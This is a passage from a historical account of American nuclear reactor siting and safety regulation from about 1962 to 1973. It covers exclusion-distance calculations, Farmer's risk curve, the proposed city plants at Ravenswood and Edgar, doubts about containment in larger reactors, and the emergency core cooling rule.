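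Indian Point's exclusion distance was shorter than the calculation gave, but the regulators thought its second containment made up for the difference. Three other reactors on the list had smaller exclusion areas than the calculation gave. Pacific Gas and Electric's 202 MWt plant was 3 miles from the nearest population center, and the Pathfinder reactor, of nearly the same power, was 3.5 miles away, while the calculation gave 4.6 miles for each. The AEC could still accept such sites because the criteria were only a guide.

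The Fermi reactor passed at 300 MWt, the power DiNunno and colleagues used in their calculation. At that power it needed to be 6.1 miles from a population center, and it was 7.5 miles away. At its design maximum of 430 MWt, the same equation gives 7.6 miles, slightly more than the actual distance. The comparison is only rough, because they wrote the method for water-cooled reactors and Fermi was cooled by sodium.

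Dresden's perfect match is weak evidence that half a mile was safe, because the AEC intended the calculation to give distances "roughly reflecting" its existing practice. In the staff's 1960 draft, the exclusion distance for a 600 MWt reactor was 0.32 mile. By 1962 it was 0.48 mile, although the dose limits and the assumed leak rate and weather had not changed. Part of the increase seems to have come from assuming that the person at the boundary breathed at a working rate instead of the daily average.

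The choice of dose limit mattered as much. If the AEC had adopted Swartout's limit of 150 rem to the thyroid, Dresden would have needed an exclusion distance of 0.8 mile instead of 0.5. Its required population center distance would have risen to almost 16 miles, making the plant about two miles too close to the nearest population center. The ACRS had feared that readers would give the numbers too much weight, and these examples suggest that its concern was justified.

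### What the intact containment was worth

DiNunno and colleagues believed their distances were generous. The leak would slow as the steam condensed and the pressure fell, which could lower the doses by a factor of 5 to 10. If the leak lasted for days, changes in wind direction could lower them by a factor of 2 to 50. About three-quarters of the time at most sites, the weather would disperse the cloud 5 to 1,000 times better than they had assumed. If the containment held, they expected the real doses to be many times lower than the calculated ones.

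They also listed the ways the calculation might be too optimistic. The total release into the building could be six times as large as assumed, and the release of long-lived solids 99 times as large. If the containment failed completely at the start, the consequences would increase by "many orders of magnitude".

According to the equation, a leak of 1 percent a day instead of 0.1 percent would move Dresden's exclusion boundary from 0.5 to 2.3 miles. If all the airborne iodine escaped at once, the thyroid dose half a mile away would rise by a factor of about 12,000, to more than 3 million rem. Even at 9.9 miles, the calculated population center distance, the dose would be tens of thousands of rem. It would not fall to 300 rem until more than 250 miles away, although the equation is unreliable at that distance.

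The assumption that the containment would hold affected the distance far more than any other in the calculation. Even if sprays, shifting winds and better weather each cut the dose tenfold, together they would offset only about a twelfth of the effect of losing the containment.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had admitted in 1960 that its generalized accident "tacitly assumed" an intact outer barrier. Its members were confident, but not certain, that a failing steel vessel or pipe would tear instead of shattering, and so would not throw fragments through the containment. They wanted some distance between reactors and cities partly in case they were wrong. The AEC gave the same reason in Part 100 for including a population center distance. But it calculated that distance by assuming that the containment held, so the formula did not ensure that the distance would be enough if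 the containment failed.

### Farmer's curve

In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety expert, proposed replacing the maximum credible accident. Wellock writes that Farmer thought it arbitrary to judge a reactor by a few accidents that regulators had chosen in advance. Under that method, reviewers give full weight to an accident they find credible and almost none to one they do not, even when the two are almost equally likely.

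The cutoff can also exclude the larger risk. Suppose a credible accident releases 1,000 curies and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, while an "incredible" one releases a million curies and has a 1 in a million chance. The credible accident releases an average of 0.1 curies a year, while the incredible one, which the reviewers set aside, releases an average of one curie a year, ten times as much.

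Farmer wanted analysts to consider a range of accidents, each with its own probability and consequences. He drew a limit on a graph of the size of iodine-131 releases against their frequency. He believed that the public disliked one large accident more than many small ones that did the same total harm, so he made the limit especially strict for large releases. A release ten times as large might have to be 30 times as rare, for instance. If he had cared only about the average release, ten times as rare would have been enough.

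This approach also offered a way to compare sites. Beattie (1975) assumed that a reactor's releases could be kept within Farmer's line, calculated the risk to the most exposed member of the public, and suggested that it would be negligible compared with everyday risks. That result depends entirely on the reactor staying within the line.

It is also easy to misread the line. A hundred different faults could each fall just below it and together produce a hundred times the risk of one. David Okrent (1975) of the ACRS set out the mathematics in a letter. If *g(c)* describes how often releases of each size *c* occur, the average total release per year is

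R = ∫ c g(c) dc

which adds up the contributions of every possible release. A limit on single accidents does not by itself limit this total. Lindell, in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, warned against confusing a boundary line of Farmer's kind with a curve that describes actual probabilities.

Farmer influenced some American engineers, including Ian Wall of General Electric, who used the curve in a method for choosing sites. AEC officials were interested but did not change their approach. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the agency, wrote that analysts could not yet be sure they had considered every way a reactor could fail and lacked adequate data on failure rates. Beck, replying to a General Electric proposal to rely more on probabilities, defended "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective". Because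 such defenses differ, one may still work after a failure that nobody thought to include in the calculation.

Later estimates supported Hanauer's caution. General Electric estimated a chance of less than 1 in 400 trillion that a reactor would fail to shut down after an ordinary disturbance. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain estimated between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. The same reactor could therefore fall far below or far above Farmer's line, depending on which estimate was used.

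Farmer was right that calling an accident "credible" involved an unstated judgment about its probability, but in 1967 nobody could supply the probabilities his method needed. Wellock notes that when the AEC's staff later set an informal goal of 1 in 10 million for any one type of major accident, they had no way to confirm that a plant met it. Engineers could measure the leak rate of a finished containment before the reactor started, but this test could not show whether the building would survive a melted core.

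## Reactors proposed in and near large cities, 1962–1968

The 1962 criteria let an owner offer safeguards in place of distance but did not limit how much distance they could replace. In December 1962, eight months after the AEC published the criteria, Consolidated Edison applied to build a 1,000 MWe plant at Ravenswood, on the Queens bank of the East River. Central Park and the United Nations were each about a mile and a half away, so the plant would have to rely almost entirely on equipment, rather than distance, to protect the public.

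### Ravenswood

The plant would have been the largest nuclear station in the world. According to the History News Network's *New York's Nuclear Future That Might Have Been*, its capacity exceeded that of all other American atomic plants combined. Con Edison wanted it in the city mainly because of the cost of power lines, many of which the company had to bury in New York at about $3 million a mile. Another plant burning coal or oil would also have worsened the city's air. Strikes had interrupted coal deliveries, and the company had no room to store a large reserve at the site.

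The AEC's sample calculation for a reactor of this power gave an exclusion distance of 1 mile, a low population zone of 16.5 miles and a population center distance of 21.5 miles. (A 3,000 MWt reactor would have needed greater distances, but oil-fired superheaters were to supply part of the heat at Ravenswood.) Con Edison's proposed exclusion area measured 675 by 550 feet. About 28,000 people lived or worked within half a mile during the day. Five million people were within five miles by day and three million at night.

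If the reactor stood in the middle of the plot, the nearest fence would be 275 feet away. In the 1962 method, the dose from inhaled iodine falls with distance to the power of 1.5. By a rough calculation, the company's safeguards would have had to cut the escaping iodine about 80-fold to keep a person at the fence within the limit for the first two hours, and more than 5,000-fold for the whole passage of the cloud. The equation is unreliable so close to a building, but no ordinary containment offered a reduction anywhere near that large.

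Con Edison proposed a double containment, an "igloo" 150 feet across and 167 feet high. The outer shell would be five and a half feet of reinforced concrete, which would also shield the neighbors from gamma rays. Inside it would be two skins of quarter-inch steel, two feet apart, with porous concrete between them. Pumps would keep the pressure in the gap below that of the outside air, so any leak in the outer skin would draw air inward. Gas that leaked through the inner skin would also collect in the gap, and the pumps would return the mixture to the building.

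Sprays would lower the pressure inside the containment after an accident. Two independent injection systems would supply the core with water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons. The company maintained that the containment would hold even if the entire core melted.

### The neighbors and the reviewers

In February 1963, some 250 to 300 people came through sleet and snow to a meeting at a Queens church. Robert Beardsly, a biology professor at Manhattan College, told them that no dose of radiation was safe. The borough president said he would oppose the plant until someone convinced him otherwise. Letters to the AEC increased through the spring and summer. Most of the writers objected to nuclear plants in cities, but few objected to them elsewhere.

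Harland Forbes, Con Edison's chairman, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in April that a few people had raised questions about genetic effects, some of them "rather silly". He thought the public had come to accept nuclear plants like any others. The next day David Lilienthal, who had chaired the AEC from 1947 to 1950, told the same committee that he "would not dream of living" in Queens near a large atomic plant. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman at the time, replied in a speech that November that he would live next door to one. Lilienthal complained that Seaborg had prejudged an application the AEC was still reviewing.

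The New York City Council considered banning industrial reactors and heard 59 witnesses in June. Seaborg warned the council that federal law probably left the decision to the AEC alone. In August the *New York Times* asked why the plant had to be in the middle of the city. The Supreme Court had declined in the Fermi case to require "compelling reasons" for a site near many people, so the AEC did not have to consider that question.

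People elsewhere were watching the dispute. Schwob's *A Question About Tomorrow* quotes the journalist Richard Hunt, who wrote in 1963 that if New Yorkers accepted a reactor as a neighbor, most Americans in cities could expect to do the same one day.

The AEC's staff reviewed the containment first, since the rest of the design would not matter if the containment was inadequate. Computer calculations indicated that the plant would exceed the dose limits of the 1962 criteria even if every safeguard worked as planned. Con Edison might have corrected this with a better design. But the staff also concluded that the problem of demonstrating "a guaranteed essentially zero release of fission products" after a major accident appeared "overwhelming". Con Edison could not easily resolve this by adding equipment, because the staff doubted that anyone could prove in advance that the equipment would work.

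Near-zero release was a much stricter test than the dose limits in the 1962 criteria. ACRS members reviewing the plant also thought that even a very small release might be intolerable at this site. They saw "many paths" by which radioactive material might bypass the double containment. One member called the site "lousy", and another suggested looking for a different one. Con Edison's officials answered that transmission would cost too much.

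### Why Con Edison withdrew

Con Edison withdrew the application on January 3, 1964. Forbes told Seaborg that the company could buy a large block of hydroelectric power from Canada on good terms. The Electricity Forum's *Con Ed’s vision of a nuclear future* quotes the company as saying the decision "had absolutely nothing to do with the public opposition".

Con Edison had in fact been negotiating for the Canadian power since 1963 and had said that it would postpone all new plants if it reached an agreement. The estimated price was 5 to 6 mills per kilowatt-hour (a mill is a tenth of a cent), compared with 6.5 to 7 mills from Ravenswood. But the Canadian price covered delivery only to the edge of the company's territory in Westchester County and excluded the cost of new lines into the city. An ACRS member pointed out that month that the need for such lines had been Con Edison's main argument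 for building in Queens.

The regulators' doubts probably influenced Con Edison more than the company admitted. The staff had apparently told it their conclusions by November 1963. That month the company conceded that it needed detailed studies of safeguards that no existing plant used, and hinted that it might not go ahead.

One ACRS member had suspected that Con Edison mainly wanted to find out whether the AEC would approve any city site. If so, the withdrawal left the company without an answer. In 1968 it suggested another reactor in the city, this time underground.

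### Edgar and the ten-year proposal

The AEC asked the ACRS in early 1964 which safeguards it could rely on. The committee reported in November that good safeguards could make many more sites suitable. It trusted containment buildings and systems that condense escaping steam to keep the pressure down. But it doubted that core sprays and emergency injection systems would necessarily work in an accident, and it wanted further tests of some equipment.

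In January 1965 Boston Edison told the AEC that it wanted to build its first reactor, a 600 MWe plant, at its Edgar site in Weymouth, nine miles from the center of Boston. The company already had transmission lines there and expected no trouble with zoning or land. About 6,000 people lived within one mile, 250,000 within five and a million within ten, making it the most crowded site yet proposed except for Ravenswood.

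Harold Price, who directed the regulatory staff, did not want to repeat Ravenswood. He expected Boston Edison to design a plant that met the dose limits on paper, and the AEC would then have to decide whether it trusted the safeguards. In February his staff proposed a public policy of "continuing to exclude large cities" until the industry had more experience with large reactors and their new safety equipment. A clear rule would also save companies from spending a year or more on applications that were likely to fail.

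Clifford Beck, Price's deputy, wanted to see first how plants such as Oyster Creek and Connecticut Yankee performed. Both were over 500 MWe, and the AEC had approved their construction only in 1964. The staff thought that about ten years would be enough. Commissioner James Ramey replied that four or five might be enough and that the AEC should revisit the question in two or three. The other commissioners also doubted that the wait had to be so long, and they asked Price for a technical briefing instead of adopting his policy.

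Nobody derived either period from a calculation. Even ten accident-free years at ten large plants would not have shown that serious accidents were rare enough to allow a reactor in a city. A longer wait would have been more useful for finding common faults, such as corrosion, sticking valves and pumps that failed their tests, and for showing whether the safeguards stayed reliable as they aged.

In 1974, nine years after Price's proposal, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote to the AEC's chairman about the safety record of American commercial nuclear plants (*ACRS Documents Relating to Siting Evaluation*). The committee counted about 200 reactor-years without a nuclear accident that had injured the public. It said that no analysis of this experience could give the probability of a major accident. The record did set an upper bound of about 1.5 in 100 per reactor-year, but that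 was much too high to be useful in deciding whether a reactor should be built in a city.

In 1965 the ACRS opposed a ban. It wanted a "flexible position" that would encourage companies to improve their safeguards. But it also thought it prudent to allow only "reactors of a proven type" in cities, without a large increase in power or radical changes from reactors already in service. The largest American power reactors then running produced less than 300 MWe, and Edgar would have been at least twice as powerful as any of them. So although the committee rejected the staff's waiting period, its own condition would have delayed Edgar until a similar plant had run well somewhere else.

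The AEC's Division of Reactor Development, which promoted the technology, called a ban "unrealistic" and worried about the public image of reactor safety. Either a ban or an approval could also complicate the upcoming renewal of the industry's accident insurance.

The ACRS sent the commissioners its views in a working paper instead of its usual public report, to keep the matter inside the agency for the time being. When they met in May, the commissioners said they did not want any definition that might rule out reactors in cities. Seaborg hoped a company could start building a city reactor while operators were still gaining experience with a similar one at a remote site. That would have saved years but, like the Fermi permit, it would have let the owner spend heavily before the evidence was available.

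### Safe anywhere or nowhere

Forbes had objected to separate standards. "Either these plants are safe to build or they're not," he said, whether an accident would affect 500 people or 5 million. In *Invaluable Reactor Safety Reference*, Lochbaum (2014) asks why the AEC's reactors, if safe enough for remote areas, were not safe enough for New York City. Joseph Rengel of Westinghouse argued in 1966 that safety was just as important at a remote plant as in a city.

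The argument has some force, because a farmer half a mile from a reactor has as much right to protection as a tenant half a mile from Ravenswood. The 1962 criteria also limited only individual doses. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards explained in 1974 that those criteria could not by themselves show whether a more crowded site was acceptable, because an owner could always meet the limits by adding safeguards. The number of neighbors mattered only if regulators considered accidents worse than those the criteria covered.

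But "safe" in this argument can only mean that an accident is unlikely. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 1 percent of the people nearby. Each neighbor's risk of being killed is then 1 in 10 million a year. The accident would kill five people at a rural site with 500 neighbors and 50,000 in a city with 5 million. A government can reasonably treat those as different risks, even though the risk to each person is the same.

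The staff also had two practical replies, which suggest that the individual risks would differ as well. One was that the authorities might evacuate a few hundred or a few thousand people in time, but not millions. A wind of two meters per second would carry a release from Ravenswood over the 28,000 people within half a mile in less than seven minutes.

The other reply concerned smaller accidents, which the staff thought more likely than a catastrophe. A small release in open country could disperse before it reached many people, but in a city it would reach them at once. Under the 1962 relation between dose and distance, a release that gave 25 rem at half a mile would give only a tenth of a rem at 20 miles.

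The staff weakened their case by assuming that a major accident would probably do no more harm in a city than 20 or 30 miles outside it. That is hard to reconcile with their own siting method, under which the dose at 20 miles is about a ninetieth of the dose at one mile. A distant reactor would also harm the city only if the wind blew that way, whereas a reactor in the middle of Queens would have had people on every side.

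Con Edison itself had accepted that numbers mattered when it proposed a sliding dose limit in 1961. Forbes would have been right if the company could have shown that its containment could not fail, but no one could show that.

### The end of Edgar

Boston Edison kept working on its plan through 1965. It chose General Electric to supply the reactor and held public meetings, where its president reported no opposition. Some people asked for the plant in their own community. The reviewers still viewed Edgar much as they had viewed Ravenswood.

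In January 1966 Richard Doan, the head of reactor licensing, told the company that he had found no significant safety advances in the design. He did not expect his staff to approve the site until the industry had more operating experience with the safeguards. He also said that nobody at the AEC wanted to state officially that large reactors in cities were unacceptable. A utility official called the message "a body blow", and the company moved its plant to a site near Plymouth that met the criteria.

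Two months later, Beck told a meeting of nuclear engineers that the AEC was unlikely to allow a large reactor in an urban center soon, which was close to the official version. A Con Edison official answered that his company would keep asking for city sites because of the cost of transmitting electricity.

### An unwritten limit

Con Edison had meanwhile announced a second reactor at Indian Point, 24 miles from New York City. Indian Point 2 would produce 873 MWe, more than three times as much as the first plant. During the review, ACRS members questioned whether a containment would survive a severe accident in a reactor that large. The AEC approved construction in 1966, but its staff agreed among themselves to oppose any large reactor at a site with more people around it than Indian Point.

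Public Service Electric and Gas of New Jersey was the first company to run into this limit. In December 1966 it announced a 993 MWe plant at Burlington, 11 miles from Trenton and 17 from Philadelphia. The staff told the company bluntly that the location was poor, and the ACRS unanimously agreed that it was unsuitable. At Price's suggestion, the committee avoided a flat rejection and said only that it did not see how it could endorse the existing proposal. In response, the company announced in January 1968 that it would instead build two larger reactors in thinly populated Lower Alloways Creek Township, farther down the Delaware River.

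From 1957, ACRS reports had to be published, but there was no report to publish when the advisers and staff persuaded a company to give up its site first. The contents list of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *A Compilation of Reports of The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (1985) has entries for well over a hundred projects, but none for Ravenswood, Edgar or Burlington. Another company looking for a site could therefore learn little from these three cases unless somebody at the agency told it about them.

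The staff gained a second benchmark in 1967, when Commonwealth Edison applied to build two 1,040 MWe reactors at Zion, Illinois, on Lake Michigan about halfway between Chicago and Milwaukee. The population near the site was almost as large as at Indian Point, and the population farther out was somewhat larger. Edgar's surroundings were much more populous than those of either site.

| People living within | Indian Point | Zion | Edgar |
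|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mile | 1,080 | 1,260 | 6,000 |
| 4 miles (5 for Edgar) | 38,730 | 38,855 | 250,000 |
| 10 miles | 155,510 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |

The staff approved Zion largely because it resembled Indian Point 2, but they made Commonwealth Edison add charcoal filters to remove iodine from the air inside the containment. The company had planned to rely on chemical sprays alone, and the staff calculated that the iodine dose could exceed the guidelines in bad weather. The ACRS wanted further safeguards because Zion's reactors were larger. The company agreed to research the committee's concerns and change the plant if necessary.

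The ACRS also tried to quantify the comparison. It imagined a reference site whose population density at every point was the average of those at Indian Point and Zion. It then assumed the same series of large releases at this site and at a proposed one. The smallest release gave a dose of 25 roentgens half a mile away, and the largest gave that dose six miles away. For each release, the ACRS compared the two sites by the total dose to the population and by the number of people who would need to leave or would receive more than 25 roentgens. It averaged the ratios and combined them into a single index. The reference site scored 1, and a site with twice its density everywhere would score 2.

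The index could rank sites without anyone knowing how likely the releases were, but it could not show whether a score of 1 was safe. The committee gave a version to the staff in 1970 for further development and kept using it informally.

A higher score also did not always mean refusal. In 1969 the New Jersey company proposed two reactors of about 3,400 MWt each on Newbold Island, 4.5 miles from Trenton and 11 from Philadelphia, closer to both cities than Burlington had been. In its letter *Public Service Electric and Gas Company* (1969), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called the site "not unacceptable", provided that the company took extra precautions. The committee expected some satisfactory experience with reactors of the same general type before the AEC issued a construction permit, and with reactors of the same power before it issued an operating license. This was close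 to what Seaborg had wanted in 1965, which was to let construction go ahead while other plants supplied the evidence. The company eventually moved this project, too, to Lower Alloways Creek.

The benchmark let the staff respond consistently when a company proposed a site like Burlington, but it was based on precedent rather than an estimate of acceptable risk. The AEC had originally approved Indian Point in 1956 for a reactor of 585 MWt. Ten years later, the staff used the population around Indian Point as the limit for reactors several times as powerful.

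## Larger reactors and doubts about containment, 1965–1973

At Indian Point and other sites near cities, the AEC relied on a containment that it expected to hold even if the core melted. In 1965 and 1966, members of the ACRS began to doubt that containment would hold for the much larger reactors utilities were ordering. Their doubts made emergency cooling the most important safeguard. In 1973 the AEC also halted increases in reactor size for several years.

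### Design by extrapolation

In 1963 General Electric agreed to build Oyster Creek for a fixed price of $66 million. Under this "turnkey" contract, the utility only had to start up the finished plant. Westinghouse made similar offers. Walker and Wellock report that the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on such contracts, but the low prices attracted buyers. Manufacturers sold 4 reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Utilities had also begun to pool their power, so a company with a very large plant could sell its surplus to its neighbors.

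| Year | Plants on order or proposed | Largest American commercial plants in service |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Oyster Creek, 515 MWe | under 300 MWe |
| 1965 | Dresden 2, 715 MWe | under 300 MWe |
| 1966 | Indian Point 2, 873 MWe | under 300 MWe |
| 1967 | Zion, two reactors of 1,040 MWe | under 300 MWe |
| 1973 | slightly above 1,300 MWe | first plants of about 1,100 MWe starting up |

When Oyster Creek began operating in 1969, the AEC had already approved construction of 38 larger reactors, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 MWe. Engineers called this way of scaling up "design by extrapolation". They had used it for coal plants since the early 1950s, apparently with success, but by the late 1960s the biggest coal units were proving less reliable than their owners had hoped.

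The AEC's reviewers had little time to study the new designs. Between 1965 and 1970, their caseload grew by about 600 percent, while the number of reviewers grew by about 50 percent. The average review for a construction permit lengthened from about a year to more than 18 months.

### The pressure vessel

The core of a water-cooled reactor sits in a steel pressure vessel, a tall cylinder that also holds the cooling water. For the same pressure *p*, radius *r* and wall thickness *t*, the stress in a cylinder is about twice that in a sphere like the one at West Milton:

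stress = pr / t

A vessel twice as wide needs a wall twice as thick to hold the same pressure at the same stress. In a vessel 14 feet across with a wall 8.5 inches thick, a pressure of 2,250 pounds per square inch produces a stress of about 22,000 pounds per square inch in the wall. Thick steel is difficult to weld and inspect, and neutrons from the core gradually make it more brittle.

Other industries had used pressure vessels safely for decades, but they inspected them regularly and repaired the cracks. Nobody was doing this for reactor vessels. In 1965 David Okrent of the ACRS asked what would happen if the vessel at Dresden 2 burst. A General Electric representative replied that the containment could withstand a partial break but not a complete one.

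The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards approved Dresden 2, which was in a rural area 14 miles from Joliet, Illinois, but it did not want utilities to cite the decision as a precedent for sites near cities. It explained its concern to Seaborg in a public letter. The committee's *Reactor Pressure Vessels* (1965) said that engineers generally designed containments on the assumption that a sudden, large rupture of the vessel was "incredible". The committee agreed that the probability was very low. But it expected reactors to become larger, more numerous and closer to cities, so it recommended better inspection, containments that flying pieces of steel from a burst vessel could not pierce, and emergency cooling that would work even if the vessel broke and moved.

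Manufacturers were angry. "We always have to prove—they can just think, opine," one industry representative complained. The complaint was partly fair, because a committee that only gives advice can keep raising possible accidents without paying for the safeguards. A spokesman for Babcock and Wilcox, which made reactor vessels, believed that the possibility of a massive failure had been "reduced to zero", but too few large vessels were in use for anyone to have shown this.

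The committee got the better inspections it wanted. In 1967 the AEC published detailed criteria for building and inspecting vessels, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers later put many of them into its own code. But designers did not develop a plant that could survive a burst vessel. So far, as the industry expected, no commercial reactor vessel has burst, but inspection was still needed. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

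### How a larger core could breach its containment

If a large pipe breaks and emergency pumps and tanks do not replace the lost water, decay heat can melt the fuel even if the vessel is intact. Experts thought the containment in the early, smaller plants would hold even if the fuel melted through the vessel.

Larger reactors made it less likely that containment would hold if the fuel melted. They produced more decay heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion to the power. A larger mass of melted fuel would also be harder to cool, because it produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. A mass with five times the volume of another and the same shape has only about 2.9 times the surface, so each square foot must carry away about 1.7 times as much heat.

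The main fear was that a large melted core would burn through the vessel, then through the concrete floor of the containment and into the ground. Engineers called this the "China syndrome", after the direction in which the fuel would be heading. It might also fall into water and cause a steam explosion. Or the containment could fail because of hydrogen, which forms when hot steam reacts with the zirconium metal of the fuel cladding:

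Zr + 2H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2H₂

The reaction gives off more heat, and the hydrogen can burn or explode.

If melting fuel can break the containment, the two barriers are no longer independent. Suppose the chance of a core melt is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the containment independently fails in one accident out of 100. The chance of a large release is then 1 in a million a year. But if a core melt always breaches the containment, the chance of a large release is 1 in 10,000 a year, which makes the risk to the public 100 times as high even though the plant's equipment is no more likely to fail.

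In November 1965, ACRS members still discussed core melting and containment failure as independent events. By June 1966, an ACRS subcommittee was asking what a large amount of molten fuel would do to the containment.

### Indian Point 2 and Dresden 3

Two applications forced the committee to confront the problem. Dresden 3 was identical to Dresden 2, which the AEC had already approved, and one member predicted that the committee would at last "have a very easy time with a major power reactor". Indian Point 2 would stand on a site that already had a reactor. But when the members asked in June about core melting, neither the utilities nor the manufacturers had satisfactory answers.

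General Electric, which was designing Dresden 3, had no way to stop a melted core and relied on preventing a meltdown. For Indian Point 2, Westinghouse offered a "core catcher", a water-cooled structure below the reactor vessel meant to catch and solidify molten fuel, but the company did not treat it as a proven safeguard. Both companies agreed to improve their emergency cooling instead.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1966) described the new arrangements for Dresden 3. High-pressure pumps would add water while the reactor was still under pressure, and a separate system would flood the vessel quickly once the pressure fell. The plant would also have two core spray systems and a connection for bringing in river water. General Electric promised equivalent changes at Dresden 2. The committee considered Indian Point 2 at four committee meetings and three subcommittee meetings before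 finishing its review in August (*Report on Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit No. 2*, 1966).

The committee approved both plants but drafted a strong letter to go with the approvals. The members wanted designers to find ways for a reactor to withstand a melted core even if emergency cooling failed, and they hoped these would be highly developed within two years. In September, the commissioners asked the committee not to send the letter. They worried that the public might misunderstand it, especially since Indian Point 2 had opponents, and Seaborg proposed a task force to study the problem first. Some members protested that they had approved the plants on the understanding that the letter would go out, but the committee agreed to wait.

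In October 1966 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards sent a milder letter, *Report on Reactor Safety Research Program*, asking for prompt research on what large masses of molten fuel would do in contact with water and steam. The committee also wanted industry to study designs that could cope with a broken pipe followed by a failure of emergency cooling. It presented these as research needs and did not mention that these concerns had prompted changes to two plants.

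When the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards later reviewed Indian Point 2 for operation, it agreed with Consolidated Edison that the core catcher was "not essential". The plant now had four accumulators, tanks of pressurized water that would empty into the reactor without pumps if a large pipe broke. The company had replaced the core catcher, an unproven means of containing a melted core, with more equipment to prevent melting, which also had not been tested in a real accident.

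### The Ergen report

William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory led the AEC's task force. Six of its other members came from industry and five from AEC-funded laboratories and research institutions. Ergen warned the ACRS in December 1966 that this membership might make the report too optimistic. He and a minority of his colleagues considered publishing a dissent because many of the conclusions rested on judgment instead of "solid fact". They dropped the idea after the majority agreed to revisions.

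The AEC had wanted the report within about two months, but it did not come out until October 1967. The task force concluded that nobody could be certain that existing containments would survive if emergency cooling failed and much of the core melted. After a complete break of the largest pipe, the fuel might get through the containment within a few hours or a few days. The report was the first official public acknowledgment that an accident could itself break the containment. The WASH-740 update had attributed the escape of radioactive material to some separate mishap, such as an open door.

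Ergen's group nevertheless judged that existing emergency cooling systems were reliable enough to prevent a melt. It recommended more research on them and higher standards for pipes, pumps and valves. The ACRS considered work on designs that could survive a melted core urgent, but the group proposed only a "small-scale, tempered effort". The ACRS told Seaborg in February 1968 that it was disappointed.

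The AEC published the report, but its press release did not mention the findings. The agency also removed the report number that would have made a copy easier to order.

From then on, the AEC concentrated on preventing a core melt, because it could no longer be sure of containing one. It still required strong containments. When General Electric suggested that better emergency cooling might allow "compensating adjustments" in other safeguards, Clifford Beck answered that plants needed both the better cooling and the other safeguards until the chance of a major accident was negligible.

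### Tests that arrived late

Emergency cooling had to work within minutes in a core full of steam and possibly damaged fuel. As the Idaho National Laboratory notes in its history, nobody had ever tested a loss of coolant in a large reactor.

The AEC planned to fill part of this gap with the Loss-of-Fluid Test, or LOFT, a 50 MWt reactor in Idaho in which researchers would deliberately break a pipe. The agency had hoped to have it ready by 1965. In 1967 it changed the project's purpose from watching a core melt to testing emergency cooling, and the redesign virtually halted construction for two years. The contractor managed the work poorly, and strict quality requirements added cost and delay. The AEC also cut its research on ordinary water-cooled reactors from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million, partly to pay for work on breeder reactors. By early 1970, the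 agency did not expect the main LOFT tests until late 1974.

Manufacturers thought much of this research unnecessary. Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry review of the program, complained that the research concentrated on very unlikely accidents. He objected in particular to the assumption that the largest pipe would break completely and instantly, "because things don't break that way".

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small preliminary tests. They heated a model core with electricity, let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water. About 90 percent of the emergency water never reached the core. Steam pressure blocked its path, and it flowed out through the same break.

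The model was a poor copy of a power plant. Its core was nine inches long instead of 12 feet, and the model had one cooling loop, whereas real plants had two to four. With more loops, some of the water might have reached the core by another path. But the researchers' failure to predict the result raised doubts about the calculations that manufacturers used for real plants.

Early in 1971, the Oak Ridge laboratory also found that overheated cladding might swell by more than 100 percent and block the flow of water. Industry tests had indicated that it would swell by no more than 60 percent. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1967) had warned nearly four years earlier that studies of emergency cooling paid too little attention to distorted fuel.

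Oak Ridge also found that cladding could become brittle well below the 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit that manufacturers considered safe, after two minutes at 2,500 degrees or 35 minutes at 1,950. Brittle cladding might shatter when cold water reached it and leave the fuel in a collapsed pile, which would be much harder to cool than upright rods.

Stephen Hanauer, the AEC's technical adviser on regulation, took charge of a review and learned that the Idaho test model had already been dismantled and that there was no money to rebuild it. Eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT at the site would soon lose their jobs without more funding. Hanauer asked what other problems had gone unnoticed.

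The AEC tried to keep the test results from the public and at first did not even tell the Joint Committee. The *Washington Post* reported them on its front page in May 1971. Critics then asked why the AEC was licensing reactors while it still needed safety research. Budget officials had earlier questioned the need for that research because the AEC was already licensing reactors.

### The emergency-cooling rule

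On June 19, 1971, before Hanauer's group had finished, the AEC issued interim criteria. They required that, if a pipe broke, the cladding stay at or below 2,300 degrees and no more than 1 percent of it react with water or steam. Companies also had to assume that none of the emergency water would reach the core until most of the original coolant had escaped, which meant that a quarter to a third of the emergency supply would be lost.

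The criteria indirectly limited power, because fuel that produces less heat in normal operation is cooler when an accident begins and gives off less decay heat. The AEC expected that two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida would need to reduce peak power by 7 or 8 percent, and Indian Point 2 by about 2 percent.

The criteria did not end the dispute. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that emergency cooling was likely to fail and called for a halt to new operating licenses. Some scientists at Oak Ridge privately doubted that a limit of 2,300 degrees was low enough. In December 1971, the licensing board for Indian Point 2 said it did not have enough information to grant an operating license.

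The AEC then opened a national hearing so that it would not have to argue the same question over every plant. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a group of 18 utilities, and a coalition of 60 citizens' groups. The hearing board, made up of AEC employees, began work in January 1972. The hearing continued into 1973 and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

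At the end of December 1973, the AEC adopted a final rule, which is still in the Code of Federal Regulations. It lowered the maximum cladding temperature to 2,200 degrees and allowed no more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness to oxidize. The oxidation limit also took account of how long the fuel stayed hot. A temperature limit alone would have allowed fuel to stay at 1,950 degrees for 35 minutes, long enough to become brittle in the Oak Ridge tests.

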